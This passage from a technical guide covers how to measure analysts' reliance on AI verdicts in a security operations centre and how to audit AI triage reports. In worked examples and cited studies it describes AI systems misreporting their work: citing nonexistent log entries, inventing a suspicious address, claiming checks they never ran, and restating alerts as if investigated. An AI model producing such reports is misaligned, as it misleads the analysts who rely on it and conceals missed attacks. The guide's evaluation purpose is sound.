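with both kinds of override expressed as shares of all verdicts. For Team A this is 4% − 1%, a gain of three percentage points. For Team B it is 0.5% − 4.5%, a loss of four. Analysts therefore improve on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are correct. That is a demanding standard when the AI is usually right. Someone who picked 50 of these verdicts at random and reversed them would correct two or three mistakes, so Team B did only slightly better than chance.

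But accuracy gives a missed attack the same weight as a false alarm. Suppose all of Team B's overrides changed "harmless" to "malicious". The team then caught 5 attacks that the AI had missed, but also ran 45 unnecessary investigations. At half an hour each, the team spent four and a half hours on unnecessary investigations for every attack it caught, which many SOCs would gladly accept. If the 45 wrong overrides had instead closed real attacks that the AI had flagged, the result would have been disastrous, but the table would be the same. The SOC should therefore calculate both rates separately for each direction of override.

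Unlike the override rate, these figures require reference verdicts. Reviewing each of a team's 50 overrides twice, at 15 minutes per review, takes 25 hours and would distinguish the two teams here. It would not show how many wrong verdicts the analysts accepted. A team that made only five overrides, all of them correct, would score perfectly on that check while accepting 45 of the AI's 50 mistakes. Reviewers must also sample the accepted verdicts to find such mistakes. Reviewing a random 300 of a team's 950 accepted verdicts would take another 150 hours and find about 3 mistakes for Team A and 14 for Team B.

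### Whether the AI changed the analyst's mind

Raees and Papangelis describe three views of reliance. The two rates in the table correspond to the traditional view, which was used mostly in earlier studies and defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. By that definition, Team B's over-reliance is 90%, but some of its analysts might have made the same mistakes without any AI.

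Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by having people decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They exclude cases where the first decision already matches the AI's, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. The rest give two measures. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where an analyst was right at first and the AI was wrong:

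$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where she kept her right verdict}}{\text{cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the opposite cases:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where she adopted the AI's right verdict}}{\text{cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

Suppose Team B's analysts had reached the right verdict on 40 of the AI's 50 mistakes before they saw its answer, and kept it on only 5. Their RSR is 12.5%, because they abandoned 35 correct verdicts after seeing the AI's answer. If they had instead been right on only 5 at first and kept all 5, their RSR would be 100%. The override rate and the final errors on these cases would be the same, but in the second case the analysts would need better evidence or training, and warnings about trusting the AI would not help.

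A SOC should not average RSR and RAIR, because one can improve while the other declines. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that included examples of similar cases. With these explanations, RAIR was higher than with explanations that only listed the important features, and RSR was lower than with no explanation. The examples apparently made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

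*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related distinction between two problems, following the AI too often or too rarely and being unable to tell its good advice from its bad. It defines reliance as the probability of following the recommendation. Teams A and B both follow 95% of verdicts, so they have the same reliance by that definition and differ only in which 5% they reject. Telling Team B to override more or less often would not help it recognize which verdicts to reject.

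### How over-reliance arises

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* offers some explanations for why analysts accept wrong verdicts. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red-team members. They asked everyone to rate five risks of language models, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews. A few participants admitted they did not always check a model's output.

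Participants named seven human causes:

- Analysts with little expertise trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do.
- Constant use weakens the ability to check independently.
- As trust grows, behaviour drifts towards accepting everything.
- Time pressure makes the AI's answer an attractive shortcut.
- Tired or burnt-out analysts have less energy for critical thinking.
- The AI can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.
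- People feel less accountable for a decision they share with a machine.

One manager attributed the drift to habit. When the model has worked well for a while, people skip a review "because it's easier, right?", and then they skip it again.

These explanations are opinions, often about other people's behaviour. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated how carefully they check, and that presenting the risks to them may have made those risks seem more important. But a SOC can test several of the explanations. If analysts are gradually trusting the AI more, the share of its mistakes that they correct should fall over the months, even if its error rate stays level. If time pressure is a cause, the share should be lower on the busiest shifts. If accountability matters, the share should rise when analysts know that a colleague will review their decisions.

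Over-reliance would stop mattering if models never made errors, as an engineer in the study argued, but a model that is only very good may make the problem worse. If one verdict in 500 is wrong, an analyst who handles 50 a day encounters a mistake about once every two working weeks, so she has little reason to keep checking and little practice at recognising mistakes.

Loss of skill is particularly hard to measure. One analyst feared that SOCs would raise a generation of staff who could not work without language models. RSR includes only cases where the analyst's first verdict was right, so it leaves out the cases that analysts can no longer judge correctly by themselves. RSR could therefore stay at 95% while a SOC missed more and more attacks. The SOC should also report how often analysts' first verdicts were right.

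### Explanations and changed judgements

Many of the practitioners wanted the AI to show its reasoning and sources so they could check them. Others pointed out that a model can produce a sound argument for a wrong conclusion. Experiments give the sceptics considerable support. Schemmer and colleagues listed ten results from five earlier studies of explanations, of which three were positive, three were negative and four showed no effect. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also concluded that explanations had rarely produced appropriate reliance and had sometimes reduced it.

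*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent experiment, shows how an average can hide the failure. Adding written explanations to the AI's advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.515). The explanations seem to have made people agree with the AI slightly more often whether or not it was right. That improves the average when the AI is usually right, but it doesn't help people catch the wrong verdicts a SOC worries about. The result does not rule out a modest effect on correct overrides, because the confidence interval includes a fall to about 32% and a rise to about 44%.

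The security experiment by Rajhans, who works for the vendor Palo Alto Networks, looks more encouraging. It measured accuracy and how often participants changed their first judgement after seeing an explanation. Participants who saw only a confidence bar changed their judgement on 12% of alerts and were 65% accurate. Those figures were 23% and 82% when the bar came with an optional written explanation. A third design, which let people see how the verdict would change if the facts were different, led to 19% changed judgements and 78% accuracy, but it took the longest and felt the most demanding.

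Rajhans calls the 23% "justified" reversals, but her definition counts any change, right or wrong. Participants judged four alerts each per design, which gives 96 judgments per design, so 23% is about 22 changes. If all 22 corrected mistakes, the explanations were very useful. If 11 corrected mistakes and 11 introduced them, the changes added nothing to accuracy, and the design's better score came from something else. A SOC that logs changed verdicts should record whether each one was right before and after the change.

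Asking analysts how much they trust the AI is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a questionnaire about trust and reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI. People who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. Reading the evidence may have made people more sceptical, or sceptical people may prefer to read the evidence.

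Some explanations are easier to check than others, which may account for part of the disagreement between studies. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If an AI closes an alert about a foreign login "because the employee is travelling" and links to her booking, the analyst can check this in seconds. If it closes the alert "because the activity fits her normal pattern", the analyst would have to repeat much of the investigation to check this.

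### Comparisons with medicine

Doctors face the same difficulty when software suggests a diagnosis. Researchers call it automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted diagnosis and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

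In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. The AI improved performance overall. But in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

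The 7% looks small partly because its denominator includes all the cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images, 7% of all assessments would be 28% of those where it was wrong. In Microsoft's phishing trial, seeing the AI's wrong verdict raised the miss rate from 17% to 46%, but the AI had wrongly cleared just one email in 25, so the effect across all emails would be only about 1%. However, the pathology figure may include some ordinary inconsistency. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so it is unknown how many experts would have changed their answers anyway.

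Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of the estimates and found that it did not make these reversals more frequent, but did make the resulting errors larger. This only partly matches what the SOC practitioners believed. Experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an analyst's confidence in an assisted verdict is poor evidence that she checked it.

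Several studies of experts have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of those that found it gave online crowd workers tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave unfamiliar tasks to people with relevant expertise. Three tested experts on their real work and found much weaker effects. The four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on familiar work.

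Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the published studies comes from participants who had little reason to try hard. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, whereas doctors are responsible for a patient. Raees and Papangelis have a similar concern, since 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed used novices. The explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in difficulty and in how they measured bias, and four studies are weak evidence that experts are safe from it.

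Training may help outside medicine too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, according to estimates from a statistical model. However, cadets differ from the public in more than training.

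The participants in Microsoft's trial were security analysts, and the over-reliance effect was still large. They were judging another company's emails for a small payment, which may have made them less careful. An analyst who triages her own employer's alerts is an expert doing familiar work, so she may well be less prone to over-reliance than a crowd worker. But when she is closing her hundredth harmless alert of the night, she might not be much more careful than the trial's participants were.

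### Signals a SOC can collect itself

A SOC therefore needs evidence from its own analysts, and some of it takes little effort to collect. Review time can be calculated from the timestamps in the decision record. If the relevant logs take at least 30 seconds to open and read, an analyst who accepts a verdict after five seconds has not read them. Short times are more informative than long ones, since an alert may sit open while the analyst talks to a colleague. But even a short time doesn't prove carelessness, because the analyst may have just handled an identical alert. And if managers start judging analysts on review time, some will soon keep alerts open just long enough to look careful. A record of which logs the analyst opened is less likely to mislead by accident, but it takes some engineering, and an analyst can open a log without understanding it.

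Splitting overrides by whether the AI called the alert malicious or harmless takes little analysis. In the first worked example of 1,000 alerts, the AI called 48 malicious, wrongly in 40 cases, and 952 harmless, wrongly in 2. Perfect analysts would therefore override 83% of the malicious verdicts and 0.2% of the harmless ones, although the first rate could be mistaken for excessive distrust of the AI and the second for blind acceptance. If the analysts missed the 2 attacks but did everything else perfectly, the overall override rate would fall from 4.2% to 4.0%, a change probably too small to notice on a chart. Even the split would show only that analysts overrode none of the harmless verdicts, which might mean that there were no mistakes to correct.

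Splitting overrides by alert type can reveal problems such as the nightly backups, but it also produces small groups whose override rates vary a lot by chance. If the SOC divides 1,000 verdicts equally among 20 alert types, and analysts override 5% of each type in the long run, one or two types will probably show no overrides. Reviewers should read a few cases from any type with an unusual rate before anyone draws conclusions about it.

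The SOC can also hide the AI verdict until the analyst has recorded her own, as RSR and RAIR require. This takes much more work, because she has to investigate without the AI's answer, and the SOC loses some of the time it hoped to save. It also requires many alerts. If 5% of the AI's verdicts are wrong, 200 alerts will include only about ten mistakes, and RSR covers only those the analyst initially judged correctly.

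Recording a verdict first also changes the behaviour the SOC is trying to measure. Raees and Papangelis list this kind of exercise, which makes people think before they accept advice, among the few measures that improved appropriate reliance. Analysts who decide first will probably rely on the AI less than they do on an ordinary shift, when its verdict is on the screen from the start. The same problem affects the research, since 20 of the 22 papers used this procedure. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may also cling to their first guess even when the AI is right. A SOC that finds the exercise useful could still keep it permanently for alerts where a mistake would be serious.

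Seeded AI errors are the most direct test of whether analysts catch wrong verdicts. The SOC attaches a wrong AI verdict and a plausible explanation to a seeded case, then checks whether the analyst corrects it. If analysts correct 21 out of 30, the rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 85%. Other analysts should judge the same cases without an AI verdict. If they also miss nine, the cases are difficult, and there is no evidence that the AI's verdict misled anyone.

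Besides the usual precautions for seeded cases, somebody has to write the false explanations and tell analysts afterwards which verdicts were wrong. Obviously silly explanations make analysts look more vigilant than they are. The number of cases also matters. At the error rates in the first example, the AI would wrongly clear about 90 attack alerts a quarter, so adding 30 false clearances would increase the total by a third. Analysts who notice the increase may start doubting correct verdicts too, and the SOC would then have to count the correct verdicts they reject as a harm of the test.

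## Testing whether the evidence supports the decision

An analyst is more likely to correct a wrong AI verdict if she can check the reasons for it. A SOC can count four kinds of failure in those reasons. The AI may cite a log entry that does not exist, or a real one that does not support its claim. It may report only true facts but skip the check that would have changed its verdict. Or the record may be too thin for anyone else to work out why the SOC closed the alert.

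| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the cited evidence exist? | Valid citations, as a share of all citations |
| Does it support the claim? | Supported claims, as a share of all claims |
| Did the AI omit an important check? | Required steps completed, as a share of those required for that type of alert |
| Can another analyst reconstruct the decision? | Successful reconstructions, as a share of attempts |

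### Scoring one report line by line

At 2:11, the invented SOC's AI judged the accounts clerk's foreign login harmless. Suppose its report made these seven claims.

| Claim | Does the cited record exist? | Does it support the claim? | Would the claim favour closing the alert, if true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The account logged in from abroad at 2:10. | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. The password was correct at the first attempt. | Yes | Yes | No |
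| 3. A reputation service rates the internet address as safe. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. A second service also rates it as safe. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The clerk used her company laptop. | Yes | No, it gives only the type of browser | Yes |
| 6. She logged in from the same country in March. | No | No | Yes |
| 7. She is probably travelling. | None cited | No | Yes |

Five of the six citations are valid (83%), and the records support four of the seven claims (57%). The second claim is true but doesn't support the verdict, because an attacker with a stolen password would also enter it correctly the first time. Of the five claims that would favour closing the alert, the records support only the two about the address's reputation.

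The SOC should score those five separately, because an AI can raise its overall share of supported claims by writing more. If it added ten true sentences about time zones and browser versions, the records would support 14 of 17 claims (82%), but the case for closing the alert would be as weak as before.

To count omitted checks, the SOC needs a list of required steps written before it reads the report. Suppose its list for foreign logins has five steps: look up the address, compare the country with past logins, identify the device, check travel records, and review what the account did next. If the AI's query log shows only the first and last steps, the AI omitted three of the five. The SOC should take this count from the log, since an AI can report that it checked travel records when it didn't.

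The travel check would have changed the verdict, because the clerk had no travel booked. The AI could have looked that up at 2:11, before the account gained administrator rights.

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) offers a starting point for such lists with a checklist for SOC reports, based on 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Its items include whether the analyst compared the activity with normal behaviour, looked at related alerts from around the same time, and considered whether the activity fits the device's role. A SOC would have to choose the relevant items for each type of alert, much as the Cloud Security Alliance did for its completeness score. It should also test the wording, because when two experienced people tried the checklist on ten reports, they agreed on whether a report satisfied an item for only a little over 60% of the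 items.

Software can do most citation checking by searching the saved query results for every record number and internet address in the report. This would have helped at the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, where, on one ticket, the AI named a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor anything it had looked up. The invented address fitted the pattern in the alert, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from.

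The university's assistant later attached a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model could make up text but could not produce the image. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the next 105 tickets. A screenshot is good evidence that a page exists, but somebody still has to read it to check whether it supports the claim.

### Repeated evidence

The two reputation ratings in the invented report look like two reasons to close the alert. If the second service copies its ratings from the first, they are one reason. The difference can be large, and Bayes' rule shows how large:

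$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{rated safe} \mid \text{harmless})}{P(\text{rated safe} \mid \text{malicious})}$$

Suppose that nine in ten foreign logins of this kind are harmless, so the odds are 9 to 1, and that the first service rates 90% of harmless addresses as safe, but also 30% of malicious ones, perhaps because attackers rent clean addresses. A safe rating then triples the odds to 27 to 1, which leaves a 3.6% chance of an attack. An equally good rating from an independent service would triple the odds again, to 81 to 1, and reduce the chance to 1.2%, while a copied rating would leave it at 3.6%. An AI that treated five copies of the same rating as independent would put the chance of an attack at about one in 2,200.

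The copying is often hard to see. An AI may write a guess into a ticket, and a second AI may later cite the ticket as confirmation. At the university, an alert reported that a computer had contacted a service that shows users their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware also uses this service, and the alert linked to a page about one example as background. The AI looked up that malware and reported it as though it had been found on the computer. The alert, the link and the lookup all came from a general remark about the detection rule, and none of them was evidence about this computer. Checking only the citations would have missed the error, because the page was real.

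A reviewer should trace each piece of evidence to where it was first observed and count the separate origins. Two services that run their own tests may still miss the same things, but they give the reviewer two observations to compare.

People who accept the same evidence may also weigh it differently. Analysts at the university reused the AI's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. On seven tickets, the AI's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Five of those disagreements were about how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when a detection rule had marked the traffic as malicious. A written policy for that situation might have settled them, but checking more citations would not have.

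### How SIR-Bench tests an investigation

An AI can complete every required step of an investigation and still learn very little. *SIR-Bench*, a benchmark from Amazon Web Services, counts what an AI discovers beyond the alert. This is meant to catch "alert parroting", in which an AI restates the alert and presents the result as an investigation.

The test cases began with 129 patterns from Amazon's past incidents, which were re-enacted in test cloud accounts so that the attacks left genuine log entries. Variations written by a language model and reviewed by engineers brought the total to 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless. Security engineers listed what a thorough investigation of each case should find. A finding counts as new if it was not in the alert, bears independently on whether an attack took place, and required a query to discover. For an alert about a stolen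 access key, a new finding might be that somebody used the key to enter a second account and copy files.

Amazon's own investigation agent produced these results.

| Type of case | Attacks detected | Harmless cases rejected | Expected new findings discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force (password guessing) | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
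| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |
| All cases, as reported | 97.1% | 73.4% | 41.9% |

The cases about malicious files show why a SOC should measure evidence separately from verdicts. The agent detected 96% of those attacks but found only 18% of what it should have. It also called more than half of the harmless cases malicious, so its high detection rate probably owes much to a tendency to label cases malicious. The researchers attribute the weak results to the logs, which record actions in the cloud account but not what happens inside a computer. That explanation is fair, but a SOC with the same logs would have the same problem.

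The agent also used every tool the researchers expected on every type of case. A SOC that counted only completed steps would have given it full marks.

Some of the totals do not match the rows. Weighted by the number of cases, the rejection rates average 68.6%, which would mean about 100 false alarms instead of the 85 reported. The overall share of new findings equals the highest of the four rows, although their average is about 34%. The paper also reports that the agent made at least five new findings in 68.4% of attack cases but at least three in only 64.6%, which is impossible. The detection rates match their total. The figures for depth need correcting before anyone uses them as a target.

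The comparison with people is weaker still. *SIR-Bench* attributes its human detection rate of 85–90% and rejection rate of 70–80% to "SOC operational data", but it cites no source for the data and does not give the number of analysts or alerts. The figures do not come from people working the benchmark's cases, and a SOC's ordinary records tend to overstate detection rates. Analysts' true detection rate could be lower than 85%, or higher on cases as well documented as these, so the benchmark cannot show that the agent outperforms them.

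A SOC also can't expect the same results on its own queue. Attacks make up 60% of the benchmark, and about 84% of the cases the agent called malicious were malicious. The invented SOC has 1,000 alerts, 10 of them attacks. With the same error rates, the agent would flag about 273 of those alerts, and fewer than 4% of the flagged alerts would be attacks.

The benchmark's way of judging investigations is also better at catching unsupported escalations than unsupported closures. Its AI judge assumes that no attack took place and gives credit only for concrete evidence of one. This penalises an agent that escalates an alert without finding anything, whereas closing the alert on the same lack of evidence would match the judge's assumption. A SOC worried about wrong closures needs a second judge that assumes an attack took place and requires evidence that the alert is harmless.

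### Assurances from other tools

Some of the evidence an AI uses to close an alert comes from other security tools, such as a firewall that reports a blocked connection or a virus scanner that reports a removed file. These tools are sometimes wrong. *Trusting the Tool* tested how language models handle such errors in the related task of looking for vulnerabilities in code.

The models read code together with notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. The false notes either reported a safety check that was missing (a false assurance) or reported that a check was missing when it was there (a false alarm). The models could have detected either error by reading the code. The researchers compared each result with the model's performance with accurate notes on the same parts of the code. False assurances led models to find fewer of the real vulnerabilities, by up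 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and in two they raised it, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

One model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers had it check each claim as a separate task, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore recognise most of the false assurances, but usually did not check them unless given that separate task. Based on the models' answers, the researchers suggest that an alarm gives the model something to search for, while an assurance implies that somebody has already checked. They do not claim to have proved this.

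Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the code samples used to choose the wording. On new samples, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Checking each claim in a separate step and then showing the model which ones had failed worked better, raising one model's accuracy on new samples from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain was not statistically significant.

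Alert triage may differ, since the AI often has to fetch the contradicting evidence instead of reading it on the same page. That would probably make false assurances harder to catch. A SOC can test this with seeded cases. It could take a known attack, add a label saying the virus scanner removed the malware, and leave a record in the logs of the malware still running. It would then run the case again without the label and compare the verdicts.

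The SOC should try false alarms on harmless cases too. *Trusting the Tool* combines the two effects in one measure:

$$A = \text{shift towards "safe" after false assurances} - \text{shift towards "unsafe" after false alarms}$$

Both shifts are measured against true notes on the same code. If a model followed both kinds of error equally, *A* would be zero. *A* averaged 0.16 across seven models not used to develop the measure. Testing both directions also guards against a misleading result, because an AI that calls nearly everything malicious will seem to resist false assurances while ignoring all the evidence.

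### Details that summaries leave out

After an investigation, someone has to summarize the ticket, and managers, auditors and later analysts often read only that summary. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said that analysts spend a lot of time filling in report templates, and some had tried using language models to do the writing.

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested this at Google. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, the full investigation notes from 50 closed incidents and had it write summaries. Fifteen analysts compared these with the summaries people had written at the time, without being told which was which. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They said the AI had omitted important details in 35% of the comparisons and made factual errors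 in 42%.

Those percentages are shares of comparisons, and each summary appeared in about four comparisons, so the 35% figure is not the share of summaries that had gaps. The analysts mentioned the faults when they explained their preferences, and they spent a median of under three and a half minutes on each incident, so they may well have missed some. Newer models probably do better, but a SOC cannot assume so without checking.

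The omissions matter because the model had the details. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the investigation was incomplete, which calls for more queries, or the summary was incomplete, which calls for better writing. The reviewer needs the query log to tell which. The notes can also cause errors, because analysts write down hypotheses as they work and later abandon some of them. A model that summarises the whole ticket can report an abandoned hypothesis as a finding.

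Summaries that analysts edited from an AI draft did much better. Two other analysts preferred them to the original human summaries 77% of the time and preferred the originals 11% of the time. The editors had the incident's details in front of them, so they had a chance to notice omissions that an analyst who edits a draft without opening the ticket would have no way to see.

A SOC can measure omissions by having someone who hasn't seen the summary list the facts a reader would need. If the list for the accounts clerk's case has eight facts and the summary contains six of them, the summary is 75% complete. The reviewer should also note which facts are missing, because leaving out the administrator rights would mislead the reader about the attack, while leaving out the detection rule's version would be a minor flaw.

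### A reconstruction test

One practitioner told Okada and colleagues that a good report has no gaps between its evidence and its conclusion, and that "a third party could reproduce the same reasoning". Their checklist asks about the links between evidence and conclusions, but a reviewer who ticks that item has judged only that the reasoning looks easy to follow. A SOC can test reviewability directly by having a third party try to reproduce the reasoning.

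A second analyst reviews a case using only its saved record, without searching the logs or asking the first analyst. Her copy of the record leaves out the AI verdict, the final decision and any notes that reveal them. She has ten minutes to give a verdict and cite the entries that support it. She then reads the original decision and says whether it rested on the same evidence.

Suppose the invented SOC tries this with 50 records.

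| Second analyst's result | Records |
|---|---|
| Same verdict as the original, supported by the record | 34 |
| Different verdict, supported by the record | 4 |
| A verdict without adequate support | 5 |
| No verdict within ten minutes | 7 |

The SOC counts the first row as successful reconstructions, which gives a rate of 68%, with a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 79%. In the four cases with different verdicts, the records were good enough for someone unfamiliar with the case to challenge the decision, so the SOC should send those cases for a full review. The 12 failures need better records, whether or not the original decisions were right.

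The invented AI report on the clerk's login would fail this test because its two safe ratings come from one source and it has no supported explanation for the foreign country. A careful reader could not justify closing the alert based on it.

The test should draw half its records from confirmed attacks to make guessing much less useful. If they all came from the ordinary queue, a second analyst could match nearly every original decision by always answering "harmless". Someone else should mark the justifications. The 68% describes this mix of records and not the SOC's whole output, so the SOC should also publish separate rates for closed and escalated alerts.

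The SOC wants a reviewer with as much local knowledge as possible for reference verdicts, but it should choose an analyst with less for this test. A colleague of the university's analysts would know that students often ran tunnelling software, and might not notice that the record lacked this fact. Someone from another team would get stuck, which would reveal the gap.

Fifty attempts take a little over eight hours, plus marking. The time limit is a matter of judgement, but it should be long enough to read the record and too short to redo the investigation mentally. The SOC should keep the limit the same each quarter so that it can compare results.

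### Automated scoring and persuasive reports

Reading every report this closely is impractical at 500 alerts a day, so a SOC may want an AI to score the reports. Okada and colleagues tested how well this works on 40 real SOC reports and 10 written by a language model. Most reports were scored by about three practitioners each, who rated selected checklist items on a scale of one to five. The researchers compared the practitioners' average scores with those from language models.

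Their method, MESSALA, has a model score each item once on a general impression and once against detailed questions tailored to the report, then reconcile the two scores. The results correlated with the practitioners' scores at 0.58 to 0.66 for five of six models, and at 0.38 for the sixth. The researchers call 0.6 fairly acceptable. That correlation is high enough for using the scores to pick out reports for a person to read, but too low for using them to judge a single report or an individual analyst.

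With the best-performing model, the more elaborate method, MESSALA, ranked items only slightly better than a simple request to score each one, with a correlation of 0.66 compared with 0.65. It reduced the typical error more, from 1.24 points to 0.89, largely because the simple request produced scores that were too high.

The researchers also planted defects in 44 good reports, for instance by deleting the reasoning behind a confident conclusion. MESSALA's comments clearly identified 29 of the defects and partly identified another 9, which together give the reported detection rate of 86%. The simple request clearly identified 16, partly identified 15 and missed 13. These counts do not include mistaken criticisms, and one practitioner noted that MESSALA sometimes exaggerated minor issues.

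All 40 real reports had concluded that the alert was benign, and the practitioners judged how good the reports were. The experiment therefore does not show whether a report with a high score is more likely to have a correct verdict. To find out, a SOC would need to compare scores with reference verdicts.

Cheaper methods also have weaknesses. *SIR-Bench* counts a finding as discovered if enough of its words appear in the same order in the agent's report, and its results agreed with human markers 91.3% of the time. But this method cannot detect contradictions. "The attacker copied files from the bucket" and "No attacker copied files from the bucket" share six of their seven words in order, so they score 0.86, and the benchmark requires only 0.42.

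MESSALA reports a cost of about four cents to score one report on ten checklist items. At that price, scoring all 45,000 of the invented SOC's alerts would cost around $1,900 a quarter. The AI scorer needs the query log and the saved evidence as well as the report, because it could not tell from the report alone that the clerk's login in March never happened.

Good writing can mislead people as well as AI scorers. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. The closest evidence from security is the over-reliance in Microsoft's phishing trial. That trial always presented the verdict and the explanation together, so its results can't separate the harm caused by the explanation. Fluent reasoning therefore plausibly makes wrong verdicts more persuasive, but none of these studies measured this effect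 separately for security alerts.

A SOC could measure how much a polished explanation sways analysts by giving two groups the same wrong verdict on the same seeded cases. One group would get a polished explanation and the other the same facts as a bare list. With 30 judgements in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 25 percentage points, so a small SOC could detect only a very large effect. Running the same comparison on an AI scorer costs a few dollars. A scorer that gives the polished version of a wrong report a higher score is not reliable enough to grade real reports.

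## Judging escalation and containment decisions

A report can fully support its verdict and still lead to the wrong action, because the evidence a SOC needs depends on what it plans to do. A 10% chance of an attack justifies half an hour of a senior analyst's time, but is a poor reason to shut down the payroll server.

### Escalation discipline

Escalation discipline means following a stated threshold consistently. If the threshold is a 1% chance of an attack, analysts escalate every case above 1% and none below it, whoever is on shift. Reviewers can check this with five measures.

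| Measure | What reviewers record |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary escalations | Escalated cases that were below the threshold |
| Missed escalations | Closed cases that were above the threshold |
| Wrong severity | Escalated cases that reviewers would rate at least one level higher or lower |
| Late escalation | Minutes from when the evidence crossed the threshold to the escalation |
| Returned cases | Cases a senior analyst sends back for lack of evidence |

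Reviewers should judge each case on the evidence saved at the time, not on how it turned out. If analysts escalate at a 1% chance of malicious activity, 99 of every 100 borderline escalations will concern harmless activity. A SOC that calls all of those escalations unnecessary will teach its analysts to stop escalating.

Missed escalations are the hardest to count because somebody has to review a random sample of closed alerts. Brigida (2025), in *How to Measure SOC Efficiency and Performance (Lessons from the Frontlines)*, suggests a warning sign that is easier to track. His team at Expel treats an incident that raised only one alert as a near miss, since wrongly closing that alert would have hidden the incident.

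He also shows why late escalation should be judged by the time to escalation, not the time to finish the investigation. Expel's best analyst spent longer investigating incidents than anyone else, but declared them within ten minutes, starting from low-severity alerts. A chart of total handling time would have made this analyst look slow.

A high share of returned cases may mean that the evidence is poor, or that a senior analyst with a long queue is sending work back to shorten it. If no cases come back, senior analysts may be filling gaps in the evidence themselves without telling anyone.

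Managers often watch the escalation rate instead, because it requires no review. The invented SOC escalates 4,500 of its 45,000 alerts a quarter, or 10%. Of those 4,500, 450 are attacks, and we assume the SOC wrongly closes another 50 attacks. In the next quarter, the escalation rate falls to 6%. The table gives three possible explanations.

| | Attacks escalated | Harmless cases escalated | Attacks closed |
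|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 450 | 4,050 | 50 |
| **The AI got better at recognising harmless activity** | 450 | 2,250 | 50 |
| **The AI began closing more of everything** | 270 | 2,430 | 230 |
| **Fewer attacks and fewer suspicious alerts arrived** | 270 | 2,430 | 30 |

The SOC misses 46% of attacks in one of the last two quarters and 10% in the other, but the two quarters have identical escalation records. The difference therefore doesn't show up even in the share of escalations that were attacks, which is 10% in both.

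### A threshold based on losses

A SOC can derive its threshold from what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a case is an attack. Acting on harmless activity causes a loss of $L_{\text{false}}$, and failing to act on an attack causes a loss of $L_{\text{miss}}$, each compared with making the right decision. The expected loss from acting is $(1-p)L_{\text{false}}$, and the expected loss from not acting is $p\,L_{\text{miss}}$. The SOC should act when the first is smaller:

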